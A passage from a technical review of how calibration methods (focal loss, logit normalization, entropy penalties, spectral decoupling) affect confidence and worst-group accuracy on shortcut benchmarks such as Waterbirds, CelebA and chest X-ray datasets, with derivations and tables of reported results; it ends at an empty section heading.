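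### Better accuracy or lower confidence

On Waterbirds, focal loss raised average accuracy from 84.1% to 89.3%, which could lower the ECE without any fall in confidence.

The published accuracies and ECEs limit how much each method could have changed mean confidence. A network's mean confidence cannot differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the mean but add up in the ECE. If the standard network was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was 84.1 + 12.9 = 97.0%. With focal loss, mean confidence was between 89.3 − 6.9 = 82.4% and 89.3 + 6.9 = 96.2%. Focal loss may therefore have lowered mean confidence by less than one point, with higher accuracy accounting for the rest of the drop in ECE, or by nearly 15 points, leaving the network underconfident. Mixup allows almost the same range, from 82.5% to 96.5%.

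The evidence that confidence fell is clearer on MultiNLI because focal loss hardly changed average accuracy there. If the standard network was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was 89.0%, compared with at most 85.1% with focal loss. That is a fall of at least 3.9 points, averaged over all groups.

For Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues also report the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which focal loss raised from 83.1% to 87.1%. Together with the class sizes in the test set, this implies that accuracy rose from about 85% to 91% on landbirds, but only from 81% to 83% on waterbirds. With mixup, accuracy was about 90% on landbirds and 88% on waterbirds. Most errors on landbirds probably involve water backgrounds, so focal loss may have helped landbirds on water, a minority group, much more than waterbirds on land.

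### How little the worst group counts

The benchmark reports a single ECE for the whole test set. Suppose the worst group is waterbirds on land, which make up 642 of the 5,794 test images. At 71.6% accuracy, a model trained with focal loss misclassifies about 182 of them, or 3% of the test set. Lowering its confidence by 20 points on all these errors would lower mean confidence on the test set by only 0.6 points.

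On CelebA, ECE is even less sensitive to worst-group errors. If the worst group is the 180 blond men, a model trained with focal loss misclassifies about 74 of them, in a test set of 19,962 images. Lowering confidence on all these errors from 100% to 50% would change mean confidence by 0.2 percentage points. ECE varied by more than that between runs of the same method, so a large improvement or deterioration on these errors could go unnoticed.

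The makeup of the test sets also explains why standard training looks much better calibrated on CelebA than on Waterbirds. In the Waterbirds test set, half the images have a misleading background, compared with 5% in training. A network that relies on the background is therefore wrong much more often than its confidence suggests. In CelebA, blond men are as rare in the test set as in training, so a network can rely on gender and still look well calibrated.

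Improving worst-group accuracy can raise the pooled ECE. Group DRO, which trains on whichever group has the highest loss, raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 62.6% to 89.0% but also raised the ECE from 3.3% to 8.0%. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 78.6% and lowered the ECE from 12.9% to 9.1%.

### Focal loss on medical data

Focal loss lowered the ECE on all eight non-medical datasets in the benchmark, if only slightly on CelebA, and raised it on all four medical ones:

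| Dataset | Task | ECE, standard | ECE, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Any illness, from chest X-rays | 3.4% | 10.1% |
| CheXpert | Any illness, from chest X-rays | 8.6% | 16.1% |
| MIMICNotes | Death, from clinical notes | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia, from chest X-rays | 0.3% | 11.5% |

All four tasks have two classes, and standard training already produced fairly well-calibrated models on three of them. Those models had little overconfidence for focal loss to offset, so its tendency to understate probabilities would introduce a new error. Gao and colleagues tested calibration methods on lung-cancer scans and similarly concluded that methods that work well on ordinary photographs may damage calibration on medical images.

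CXRMultisite is the closest of the four to the pneumonia detector that relied on hospital markers. Its X-rays come from two sources, one of which supplies 90% of the pneumonia patients and the other 90% of the healthy patients, so the source is a shortcut. With standard training, accuracy was 98.3% overall but averaged only 50.0% over the two classes. The network must have answered "no pneumonia" for practically everyone. It missed essentially every pneumonia patient, yet its ECE was 0.3%, because the patients it missed were less than 2% of the total. (A summary table in the same paper gives a worst-group accuracy of 50.1%, which is not possible for a network with these results. The detailed table gives 0%.)

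Focal loss left overall accuracy at 98.3% and worst-group accuracy at 0%, but it raised the ECE to 11.5%. That ECE is about what the theory predicts. For a patient with a 98.3% chance of not having pneumonia, the output that minimizes focal loss is about 90% at γ = 1 and 82% at γ = 2, which understates the probability by 8 and 16 points. Focal loss seems to have lowered the network's confidence in the same answer for nearly every patient. This probably included the missed cases, but it would not help a doctor find them.

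### Measuring confidence group by group

Yang and colleagues did not test label smoothing, logit normalization or direct penalties on confident outputs. A limited search, mainly of preprints, found no study that reports ECE or mean confidence on errors by shortcut group for any of these methods, or for focal loss or mixup.

The closest recent work compares whole datasets instead of groups. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical. They tested each model on data like its training data and on data from a changed setting, such as a different scanner, hospital or tissue stain. Besides standard training, they tried label smoothing, focal loss, a penalty on low-entropy outputs, and that penalty combined with label smoothing.

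The combination gave the best-calibrated probabilities in the changed settings, but improving calibration there often made it worse on familiar data. We would expect this from a method that lowers confidence everywhere, which helps where accuracy has dropped but hurts where it hasn't. The same trade-off could arise between minority and majority groups. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that recalibrating the model after training made all of the training penalties unnecessary.

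Like the ImageNet sketches, however, images from a new scanner may be harder to classify without pointing to one particular wrong answer.

Fairness research does look at groups within one dataset. In *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models*, Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues (2023) study calibration across groups such as men and women. They prove that a model calibrated within each group is also calibrated overall. The reverse does not hold, as CXRMultisite shows. But their groups combine people with different labels, so correct predictions that fit a shortcut and errors caused by it can fall into the same group. In CelebA, for example, grouping by sex would mix the errors on blond men with many more correct predictions on non-blond men.

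Simply calculating the ECE for each shortcut group would also be a problem, because unequal group sizes can create spurious differences in calibration. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) compared patients with light and dark skin. Most calibration measures seemed to favor the light-skinned patients, but only because the comparison had ignored the sizes of the groups.

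The ECE takes the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so random variation always adds to it, especially when bins contain few examples. If a perfectly calibrated classifier had about 75% confidence on average and its predictions were spread evenly over 15 bins, each bin would hold only 12 of the 180 blond men in CelebA. Chance alone would then produce an ECE of about 10% for the blond men, compared with about 1.4% for the 9,767 non-blond women. The blond men would appear much worse calibrated even though the classifier was perfectly calibrated on both groups.

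Mean confidence on errors avoids this bias and is fairly precise even in small groups. If confidence on 74 errors has a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the mean is 1.7 points. Researchers would also need mean confidence on correct answers to tell whether a penalty had lowered confidence specifically on errors or on all predictions. Yang and colleagues have published their code, so researchers could get both means by repeating the Waterbirds and CelebA runs and saving each test image's confidence, prediction and group.

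## Logit normalization and the size of the logits

A network's confidence depends on the size of its logits as well as on which class has the largest one. Logit normalization removes the effect of size from the training loss, so making the logits bigger no longer lowers the loss. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proposed it mainly to help networks recognize unfamiliar inputs. The paper tested it on tasks with 10 and 100 classes, but the formula behaves very differently with only two, as in Waterbirds and CelebA.

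### Length and direction

The logits of a network with K classes form a vector f with K entries. Wei and colleagues split it into two parts:

f = ‖f‖ · f̂,

where ‖f‖ = √(f_1² + … + f_K²) is the vector's length and f̂ is a vector of length 1 pointing the same way. The direction alone determines the predicted class. For a given direction, a longer vector means higher confidence. Logits of 3, 4 and 0, for example, have length 5 and give the second class a probability of 72%. Doubling all three raises it to 88%.

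Doubling the logits cuts the cross-entropy from 0.33 to 0.13 if the second class is correct, but raises it from 1.33 to 2.13 if the first class is correct. Late in training, a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so lengthening the logit vector keeps lowering the cross-entropy. Wei and colleagues confirmed that the vector's average length grew while a network trained on CIFAR-10, both for CIFAR-10 images and for photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), which weren't in the training data.

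Their loss divides the logits by their length before applying the softmax:

loss = −ln [ e^(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / Σ_k e^(f_k / (τ‖f‖)) ],

where y is the true class and τ is a constant. Inside the loss, every logit vector has length 1/τ. Doubling the logits changes nothing, and training can lower the loss only by turning the vector towards the right class.

Logit normalization can still let the probabilities inside the loss come very close to 100%, so it doesn't cap confidence the way label smoothing does. Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04 on CIFAR-10, which sets the length of the logit vector to 25. Logits of 3, 4 and 0 then become 15, 20 and 0, which gives the top class a probability of 99.3%. Normalization does remove the reason for the network's raw logits to grow. Weight decay can then shrink them without raising the loss, which is probably part of why they end up so small.

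### Unfamiliar images

Wei and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and mixed the CIFAR-10 test images with images from six other collections, including textures, scenes and house numbers. They set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. With standard training, the threshold accepted 49.5% of the unfamiliar images, and with logit normalization it accepted 15.7%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, logit normalization reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 79.8% to 58.5%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.7% with both training methods.

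The lengths of the logits show what changed. With standard training, the average was 12.8 on CIFAR-10 and 10.9 on the house numbers. With logit normalization it was 1.48 and 0.49, so familiar images had logits three times as long as unfamiliar ones. (Adding a penalty on length to the cross-entropy shortened the logits too, but by about the same factor on both.)

Later tests found that the benefit depends on how unfamiliar the images are. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, separated images that resemble the training classes from images that clearly differ. The table gives the AUROC, here the chance that a familiar image gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one:

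| Training data | Similar images: standard | Similar images: normalized | Different images: standard | Different images: normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.7% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.3% | 82.7% | 90.1% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0% | 74.6% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

Logit normalization always helped with clearly different images, but on three of the four training sets it made similar ones slightly harder to detect.

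### Raw logits at test time

Wei and colleagues' method normalizes the logits only during training. At test time they computed confidence from the raw logits, which are very small after this training, so the model was severely underconfident. The ECE was 67.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.2% for standard training, and 70.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 11.7%.

With ten classes, a logit vector of length 1.48 cannot give any class a probability above about 35%, which explains the large ECE. Accuracy was 94.7%, so an ECE of 67.0% implies a mean confidence of about 28%.

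Temperature scaling corrects this by using a temperature well below 1, which makes the logits larger again. The ECE on CIFAR-10 then fell to 0.4%, slightly better than the 0.7% that standard training reached with its own temperature. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 1.7% and 2.2%. Ding and colleagues instead kept the normalization at test time, which lowered the ECE of their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 58.7% to 4.1%.

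Before rescaling, almost no prediction, right or wrong, has high confidence. Any useful claim about minority-group errors must therefore be about their confidence after rescaling or their rank by confidence.

Logit normalization makes confidence worse at ranking right answers above ordinary errors. Zhu and colleagues (2024) also tested this method and found that, compared with standard training, the AUROC for right and wrong answers fell by 1 to 4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 5 to 8 points on CIFAR-100, where label smoothing had done less harm. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell, by 0.4 to 1.7 points.

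Zhu and colleagues argue that detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar images are different problems. Errors mostly occur where two known classes overlap, while unfamiliar images mostly lie far from every known class. A method that compresses the model's confidence on familiar images to set them apart from unfamiliar ones can make right and wrong answers on the familiar images harder to distinguish.

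### A familiar background with the wrong bird

A waterbird on land fits neither description well. The combination is rare, but the network was trained on thousands of land backgrounds and about a thousand waterbirds.

Ding and colleagues show that the length of the logit vector is roughly proportional to the length of the feature vector in the layer before it, and that unfamiliar images tend to have short feature vectors. The network has learned to respond to land backgrounds, so a land background should produce a long feature vector. It also turns the logits towards "landbird". A strong shortcut would then determine both the direction and the length of the logit vector.

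If the bird and background contribute roughly additively to the logits, as they do on Waterbirds, their contributions partly cancel when they conflict, and the logit vector is shorter than it would be on a matching background. But an ordinary network's confidence already reflects this cancellation, and the network still makes confident errors.

With three or more classes, a conflict between background and object can also show in the direction of the logit vector, which normalization preserves. Suppose the background adds 4 to one class's logit and the object adds 3 to another's. The resulting vector, (3, 4, 0), points between two classes, while the background alone would give (0, 4, 0). After normalization with τ = 0.2, confidence is 72% in the first case and 99% in the second.

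Ding and colleagues also found that, with logit normalization, a network's features varied mainly along a few directions and hardly at all along many others. This makes the outcome harder to predict. If a network trained on Waterbirds kept fewer features, it could lose details of the birds or the backgrounds, and these losses would have opposite effects on the worst group. Ding and colleagues could not test this because their datasets had no labelled shortcut.

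### With two classes, direction says almost nothing

What follows is a derivation from the formula for the loss, not a reported result. Suppose a two-class network gives logits f and −f. Their length is √2 · |f|, so dividing by τ times the length leaves

1/(√2 · τ) and −1/(√2 · τ),

in one order or the other. The difference is √2/τ whatever the value of f. Every image gets the same confidence, whether the bird is clear or blurred and whether the answer is right or wrong. At τ = 1 that confidence is 80.4%, and at τ = 0.04 it is practically 100%. The loss also has only two possible values, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. It has no slope for training to follow, so the network could not learn at all.

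Real two-class networks usually have two separate outputs, a and b, which need not be opposites. As before, z is their difference, a − b. Write m = (a + b)/2 for the offset they share. The difference after normalization is

(√2/τ) · z / √(z² + 4m²).

Without an offset this is again ±√2/τ. With one, normalized confidence can vary, because it depends on how large the offset is relative to z. The three invented bird pictures from earlier show the effect, with τ = 1 to keep the numbers readable:

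| | Bird on water, right | Same bird on land, wrong | Clearer bird on land, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the logits, z | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Ordinary confidence | 99.3% | 95.3% | 88.1% |
| Normalized, no offset | 80.4% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Normalized, offset of 2 for all | 75.1% | 70.0% | 65.3% |
| Normalized, offset of 4 for the error and 2 for the others | 75.1% | 62.2% | 65.3% |

An offset that is the same for every image does not change the ranking. An error drops below the right answers only if its offset is larger than theirs.

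The normalized loss falls when such an offset moves towards zero on a training image that the network classifies correctly, or away from zero on one that it misclassifies. Training could therefore teach a network to give large offsets to the kinds of image it tends to misclassify. Once the network has memorized the 56 training waterbirds on land, however, the loss pushes their offsets towards zero, as it does for other correctly classified images, and nothing in training teaches the network to treat new images of this kind as doubtful.

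Wei and colleagues used raw logits at test time, which brings back the variation in confidence, but the loss does not control that variation. Logits of 2 and 1 have the same normalized loss as logits of 20 and 10, although the raw confidence is 73% for the first pair and 99.995% for the second. The order of raw confidences would depend on whatever sets the lengths of the logit vectors, such as weight decay and the strength of the features in each image. A vivid land background could well make the logit vector longer.

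Ding and colleagues' own variant divides the logits by the average distance to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others, instead of by the length of the logit vector. With two classes there is one boundary, at a distance of |z| divided by a constant that depends on the last layer's weights. Dividing z by this distance gives a result of the same size for every image, with or without an offset. As written, this loss would also give a two-class network no signal about which features to learn.

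Logit normalization is thus a poor fit for Waterbirds and CelebA. Among the benchmarks with labelled shortcuts, MultiNLI would be a fairer test, because with three classes the direction of the logits can vary.

### Normalizing after training

Normalization can also replace the confidence score of a network that someone has already trained. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, subtract the mean μ of the logits, divide by a generalized length and take the largest result as the score:

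score = max_k (f_k − μ) / ‖f − μ‖_p, where ‖v‖_p = (Σ_k |v_k|^p)^(1/p).

At p = 2, the p-norm is the ordinary length of the logit vector, and a larger p gives the biggest logits more influence. The user picks p on a small set of labelled images, fewer than one per class on ImageNet. Normalization changes only the ranking of the predictions, not the predictions themselves.

Cattelan and Silva tried this score and many others on 84 public ImageNet classifiers. Ranking improved noticeably in 58 of them. The most dramatic improvement was in EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate network whose ordinary confidence was bad at picking out its errors. Its AUROC rose from 77.3% to 87.4%. On the older VGG16, the new score did slightly worse than ordinary confidence, which Cattelan and Silva recommend keeping in such cases.

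The networks that gained most from the method had low confidence, which contradicted Cattelan and Silva's expectation that it would work by correcting overconfidence. They named label smoothing and mixup as likely causes of the low confidence.

Xia and colleagues tested logit normalization on networks that differed only in label smoothing. On both ImageNet and street scenes, normalization brought the smoothed networks' ranking close to that of networks trained on ordinary labels, and it had little effect on the latter. In the scene where a smoothed network had confidently labelled sidewalk as road, normalization greatly reduced the network's confidence in that error.

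Logit normalization works on smoothed networks because label smoothing pushes unevenly on the logits, so that among predictions with equal confidence, errors tend to have a larger top logit. The normalized score reflects this difference, while the softmax does not. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes makes two predictions. The top two logits are 10 and 8 in the first and 14 and 12.28 in the second, and the rest are 0 in both. The softmax gives both predictions about 85% confidence. With p = 5, their normalized scores are 0.945 and 0.920, so the second prediction, which is more likely to be an error in a smoothed network, moves down the ranking. Networks trained on ordinary labels do not show this pattern in their logits, which is why normalization barely changed their results.

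With two classes the score fails completely, again by derivation. Subtracting the mean from logits a and b leaves z/2 and −z/2. Their generalized length is 2^(1/p) · |z|/2, so the largest normalized logit is

2^(−1/p),

or 0.71 at p = 2, for every image. A score that never varies cannot rank anything.

Leaving out the subtraction does not solve the problem. The subtraction made little difference for most of the 84 ImageNet classifiers, because their logits already averaged about zero. It matters much more with two classes, because without it the score varies only with the size of z relative to the offset. Cross-entropy pushes the two logits by equal and opposite amounts, with or without label smoothing, so it never acts on the offset directly. Label smoothing therefore has no obvious way to produce the pattern in the logits that the repair relies on. Xia and colleagues reported normalization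 only for tasks with many classes. If label smoothing makes shortcut errors on Waterbirds relatively more confident, normalization will not correct that.

### Unfamiliar images that contain the shortcut

A limited search found no results for logit normalization on Waterbirds or CelebA, either for minority-group errors or for unfamiliar images that contain the shortcut, though such results may exist. Tests of other methods give some idea of what to expect.

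Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, tested how well networks trained on Waterbirds recognize two kinds of unfamiliar image. One kind keeps the familiar background but doesn't show either kind of bird, so the shortcut is present without the object. The other kind comes from unrelated photographs. The AUROC again compares familiar images with unfamiliar ones:

| Score | Shortcut present | Unrelated photographs |
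|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 77.2% | 79.8% |
| Confidence after temperature scaling | 77.2% | 79.9% |
| MDS, based on distance to the training classes in feature space | 73.8% | 90.7% |

Temperature scaling made almost no difference, as expected with two classes. MDS was 11 points better than ordinary confidence on unrelated photographs but 3 points worse when the shortcut was present. On CelebA, the AUROC with the shortcut present was 82.5% for ordinary confidence and 59.4% for MDS.

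A method can therefore get much better at recognizing unfamiliar images and still fail when the background is familiar, which is a good reason not to treat Wei and colleagues' results as evidence about shortcut errors. The test still doesn't measure those errors directly, because an image without either kind of bird has no correct label for the network to get wrong.

Regmi's own method creates training images that destroy the bird but leave the background intact, and trains the network to give uncertain predictions on them. It also fixes the length of the features before the last layer. Unlike fixing the length of the logits, this lets the difference between two logits vary from image to image, so it avoids the two-class problem. A fair test of normalization on Waterbirds could start with fixed-length features and leave out the altered images, so that any change in minority-group errors came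 from the fixed length alone.

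## Penalties on confident outputs and large logits

A more direct approach than logit normalization is to add a penalty on confident outputs or large logits to the ordinary loss. In one experiment, a squared penalty on the logits more than doubled worst-group accuracy on CelebA. This is the strongest evidence that discouraging confidence can change what a network learns.

### The entropy penalty

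Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, penalize outputs with low entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k · ln p_k.

With two classes, it is 0.69 at 50% confidence, 0.33 at 90% and 0.06 at 99%. The loss is

loss = −ln p(y) − β · H(p),

where p(y) is the probability of the true label and β sets the strength of the penalty.

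Label smoothing and the entropy penalty both penalize the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the network's probabilities p and the uniform distribution u, but in opposite directions. Label smoothing adds a multiple of KL(u‖p), which grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. The entropy penalty adds a multiple of KL(p‖u), which equals ln K − H(p) and so never exceeds ln K.

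The entropy penalty also does not depend on the label. It applies equally to right and wrong answers with the same output, so it lacks the imbalance that Xia and colleagues blame for the poor ranking under label smoothing.

With two classes, the loss on an unambiguous image is lowest where β · z · p = 1. At β = 0.36 this gives 95% confidence, the same as label smoothing with a = 0.1. On ambiguous images, the same β gives an output of 82% when the true probability is 90%, and 65% when it is 70%. The output always rises with the true probability, so a network that fitted its data perfectly would still rank images by their true probability, as it would with label smoothing or focal loss.

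Less is known about calibration, because Pereyra and colleagues tuned β for accuracy. On the MNIST digits, the best β was 1. It gave an error rate of 1.17%, compared with 1.23% for label smoothing and 1.28% for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On CIFAR-10, the best β was 0.1, which lowered the error rate from 7.04% to 6.77%, but the penalty did not help when they also trained on altered copies of the images.

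With ten classes, the loss on an unambiguous image is lowest at 48% confidence when β = 1 and at 99.96% when β = 0.1. A digit classifier with 48% confidence and 98.8% accuracy would be underconfident by about 50 percentage points. The β that gives the best accuracy can therefore result in poor calibration.

Pereyra and colleagues plotted the predicted probabilities on MNIST. Almost all were near 0 or 1 with dropout, and they were more spread out with either penalty. This shows that the penalties lowered confidence, but not that they improved calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues provide more direct evidence on calibration. In their comparison, the confidence penalty did best under dataset shift when combined with label smoothing.

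### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Starvation* that high confidence itself prevents a network from learning other features. If so, a penalty could help the network learn those features as well as lower its confidence.

With cross-entropy, the gradient on an image's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true label. Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds has so far learned only the background, which contributes 4 to the logit. The gradient on each majority-group image has then fallen from 0.5 to 0.018, and the total over all 4,555 of these images has fallen from about 2,280 to 82. Although all of these images show birds, they now do little to train the network to recognize the birds themselves.

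The 240 minority-group images still have large gradients, which total about 236. The network could learn about birds from these images, but it can also memorize them.

Pezeshki and colleagues show the effect in a small task with two crescents of points. When they shifted the crescents so that a straight line could just separate them, a network used only the points' horizontal position. Weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not change this.

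Their theory covers a very wide network, whose output is approximately a linear function of its weights, and a task with two classes. It describes training through one number per example, α_i, which ends up equal to 1 − p for that example. With weight decay, these numbers follow

change in α_i = η · [ln((1 − α_i)/α_i) − (1/λ) · Σ_j M_ij · α_j],

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and M_ij measures how much examples i and j share features, with stronger features counting for more. The sum couples the examples. Thousands of landbirds on land all share a strong background, so each one adds to the others' logits and reduces their gradients.

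Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs for two weakly coupled features. When one feature is stronger than the other, increasing its strength reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

### Spectral decoupling

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logit:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) · z².

Weight decay favours strong features, because they need smaller weights to produce the same logit. The penalty on the logit is the same whichever feature produces it.

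In the equations, the shared term disappears:

change in α_i = η · [ln((1 − α_i)/α_i) − α_i/λ].

Each example now follows its own equation, whatever features it shares with others. This step is not limited to two features or weak coupling, but it still assumes a linearized network and two classes. The equations also describe a mathematically equivalent problem, which has the same solution as training but can reach it by a different path.

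At the solution, where the change is zero, every training example has the same logit towards its true label, given by z = (1 − p)/λ. At λ = 0.1, this logit is 1.63, which corresponds to 84% confidence.

However, a network could reach a logit of 1.63 on every image either by recognizing birds or by using the background and memorizing the 240 exceptions, so equal logits do not show which features it used. The equations give a reason to try the penalty, but only experiments can show whether it helps on new images.

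### The CelebA result

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA, where blond men are the rare group, and averaged ten runs:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.61 ± 0.67% | 40.35 ± 1.68% |
| Spectral decoupling | 91.64 ± 0.61% | 83.24 ± 2.01% |
| Group DRO | 91.76 ± 0.28% | 87.78 ± 0.96% |

Spectral decoupling came within five points of group DRO with a loss that uses hair color but no group labels.

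The experiment did use group labels for tuning, though. Instead of pulling all logits towards zero, the researchers used a variant that pulls them towards a target γ:

penalty = (λ/2) · (z − γ)².

They set λ and γ separately for each class and chose the four values that gave the best worst-group performance, which requires group labels to calculate. They do not say whether they used validation or test images to choose the values.

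The values they chose also favour "blond". For non-blond people, λ was 0.088 and γ was 0.44; for blond people, λ was 0.012 and γ was 2.5. If we apply the formula as written, with positive logits meaning "blond", the loss is lowest at a logit of −1.55 (82% confidence) for a non-blond image and 4.0 (98% confidence) for a blond one. An ambiguous image halfway between the two would get a logit of 1.2, so the network would classify it as blond.

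Part of the improvement could therefore come from a greater readiness to answer "blond", which would help blond men even if the network relied on gender as much as before. An independent comparison points the same way. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, trained a ResNet-18 once with each method, using the same two targets:

| Group | Standard training | Spectral decoupling |
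|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 42.8% | 73.3% |
| Blond women | 83.3% | 96.6% |
| Non-blond women | 95.9% | 88.0% |
| Non-blond men | 99.3% | 96.4% |

Accuracy rose in both blond groups and fell in both non-blond groups. Given the sizes of the test groups, the network made about 385 fewer errors on blond people, including 55 fewer on blond men, and about 990 more errors on non-blond people. The network may still have learned better features, but a fairer baseline would be a standard network with its decision threshold moved towards "blond".

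### Better baselines and other datasets

Standard training can also do much better than 40% on CelebA. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every method. They tested spectral decoupling along with three other losses that discourage large logits. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs, for two ways of choosing the settings:

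| Dataset | Settings chosen by | Standard | Spectral decoupling | Three other losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Worst-group accuracy | 72.8% | 81.4% | 79.4–82.8% |
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 70.8% | 80.5% | 75.9–78.6% |
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | 60.1% | 69.9% | 67.8–69.6% |
| CelebA | Class-balanced accuracy | 57.5% | 70.3% | 70.8–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | Class-balanced accuracy | 69.1% | 78.7% | 74.5–77.9% |
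| CivilComments | Class-balanced accuracy | 60.7% | 67.8% | 65.6–66.8% |

Spectral decoupling improved worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, by 7 to 13 points. The last three rows matter most in practice, because class-balanced accuracy does not require group labels. On CelebA with group labels, the gain is 9 points, down from the original 43, and even this gain is uncertain because the standard runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 9.4 points).

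Unlike standard training, all four penalized losses had separate settings for each class, so some of the improvement may again come from favouring the rarer class.

The best standard run on CelebA had a loss of about 0.4 on both training and test images, the same as if the network gave every true label a probability of 67%. Puli and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate and strong weight decay had kept its logits from growing, much as the penalties do in the penalized runs. Another combination of the two settings did 20 points worse.

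Results on other tasks are mixed. Shrestha and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on Biased MNIST, where seven features, such as background color and texture, each match the digit in 70% of training images. Accuracy averaged over the groups was 41.3%, compared with 42.0% for standard training. On GQA-OOD, a set of questions about photographs, accuracy rose only from 44.8% to 46.9%. In *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021), the method raised accuracy by 8.5 points over weight decay on images with a dominant misleading feature. But the simple penalty that pulls logits towards zero had no benefit, and the version that pulls them towards target values worked only after extensive tuning.

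Spectral decoupling may also help with rare labels where no shortcut is involved. In *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2022) tested it on assigning topics to legal and biomedical documents. They averaged each method's F1 scores over all topics, so rare topics counted as much as common ones. Spectral decoupling scored higher than standard training on similarly balanced batches in five of six tests. The largest gain was on British laws with 69 topics, where the score rose from 38.8% to 59.8%.

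### When equal logits favour the bird

Puli and colleagues explain the success of spectral decoupling differently than Pezeshki and colleagues do. Their argument starts from a simple linear task in which one input always equals the label, +1 or −1. A second input, the shortcut, is ten times as large but has the wrong sign in 10% of training examples. The remaining inputs are random noise.

A linear classifier with standard training got every training example right, but fewer than 40% of the test examples when the researchers reversed the shortcut in the test data. Standard training favours the classifier that separates the classes with the smallest weights. The shortcut needs only a small weight because its values are large, and the classifier can use the noise to memorize the training examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

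If a classifier must give every training example the same logit towards its true label, it can't put any weight on the shortcut, because that would raise the logit on examples that match the shortcut and lower it on exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that, with more examples than inputs, the only solution is to use the input that always equals the label. In their experiment, spectral decoupling reached 100% test accuracy.

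They also point out that the starvation theorem does not apply to this task, because it assumes that examples share little with one another, and here many pairs share the large shortcut. Equal logits are a better explanation, but when a network has more weights than examples, as modern networks do, memorization can also produce equal logits.

This is compatible with Chidambaram and Ge's result that label smoothing can make a linear classifier ignore the object in favour of the background, though the two seem to conflict. With two classes, label smoothing also pulls every logit towards the same value, and in both results this pull favours the feature that varies less within a class, relative to its average. In Puli and colleagues' task, the reliable input never varies, while the shortcut has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 6 in the positive class. In Chidambaram and Ge's task, the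 background never varies, while the object does.

Real birds vary and real backgrounds have exceptions, so neither proof settles what happens on Waterbirds. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show why variation matters. They study linear networks on data that form clusters, such as landbirds on land, with a squared-error loss. That loss pulls every output towards a fixed target, so it already discourages outputs that are too large. If the cluster centers lie at right angles to one another, the network's weight on the direction of cluster k has the size

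w_k = π_k · ‖μ_k‖ / (v + π_k · ‖μ_k‖²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ_k‖ is its distance from the origin, and v is the average variance within clusters.

If two large clusters hold 47.5% of the data each and two small ones hold 2.5% each, all at distance 1, then all four weights are 1 when there is no variance. With a variance of 1, the weights are 0.32 for the large clusters and 0.024 for the small ones, so the large clusters have 13 times as much influence. Lim and colleagues also prove that shortcut features can still dominate under a penalty such as spectral decoupling. This is consistent with the gains on Waterbirds and CelebA, since a penalty can reduce reliance on a shortcut without eliminating it.

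There is also a practical difference between spectral decoupling and label smoothing. The table compares how strongly each loss pushes the logit towards the true label of a training image. To make the comparison fair, the strength of each penalty puts the ideal confidence at 95%:

| Logit towards the true label | −3 | 0 | 2.94 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.007 |
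| Label smoothing, a = 0.1 | 0.903 | 0.450 | 0 | −0.043 |
| Entropy penalty, β = 0.36 | 1.001 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.005 |
| Spectral decoupling, λ = 0.017 | 1.004 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.078 |

At a logit of −3, the model is confidently wrong. Label smoothing weakens the correction of this error, while the other two penalties strengthen it slightly. Spectral decoupling also pushes hardest against very large logits. These differences might make spectral decoupling better than label smoothing for minority groups, but the experiments here did not compare the two, so the success of one is only weak evidence about the other.

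### Confidence on the remaining errors

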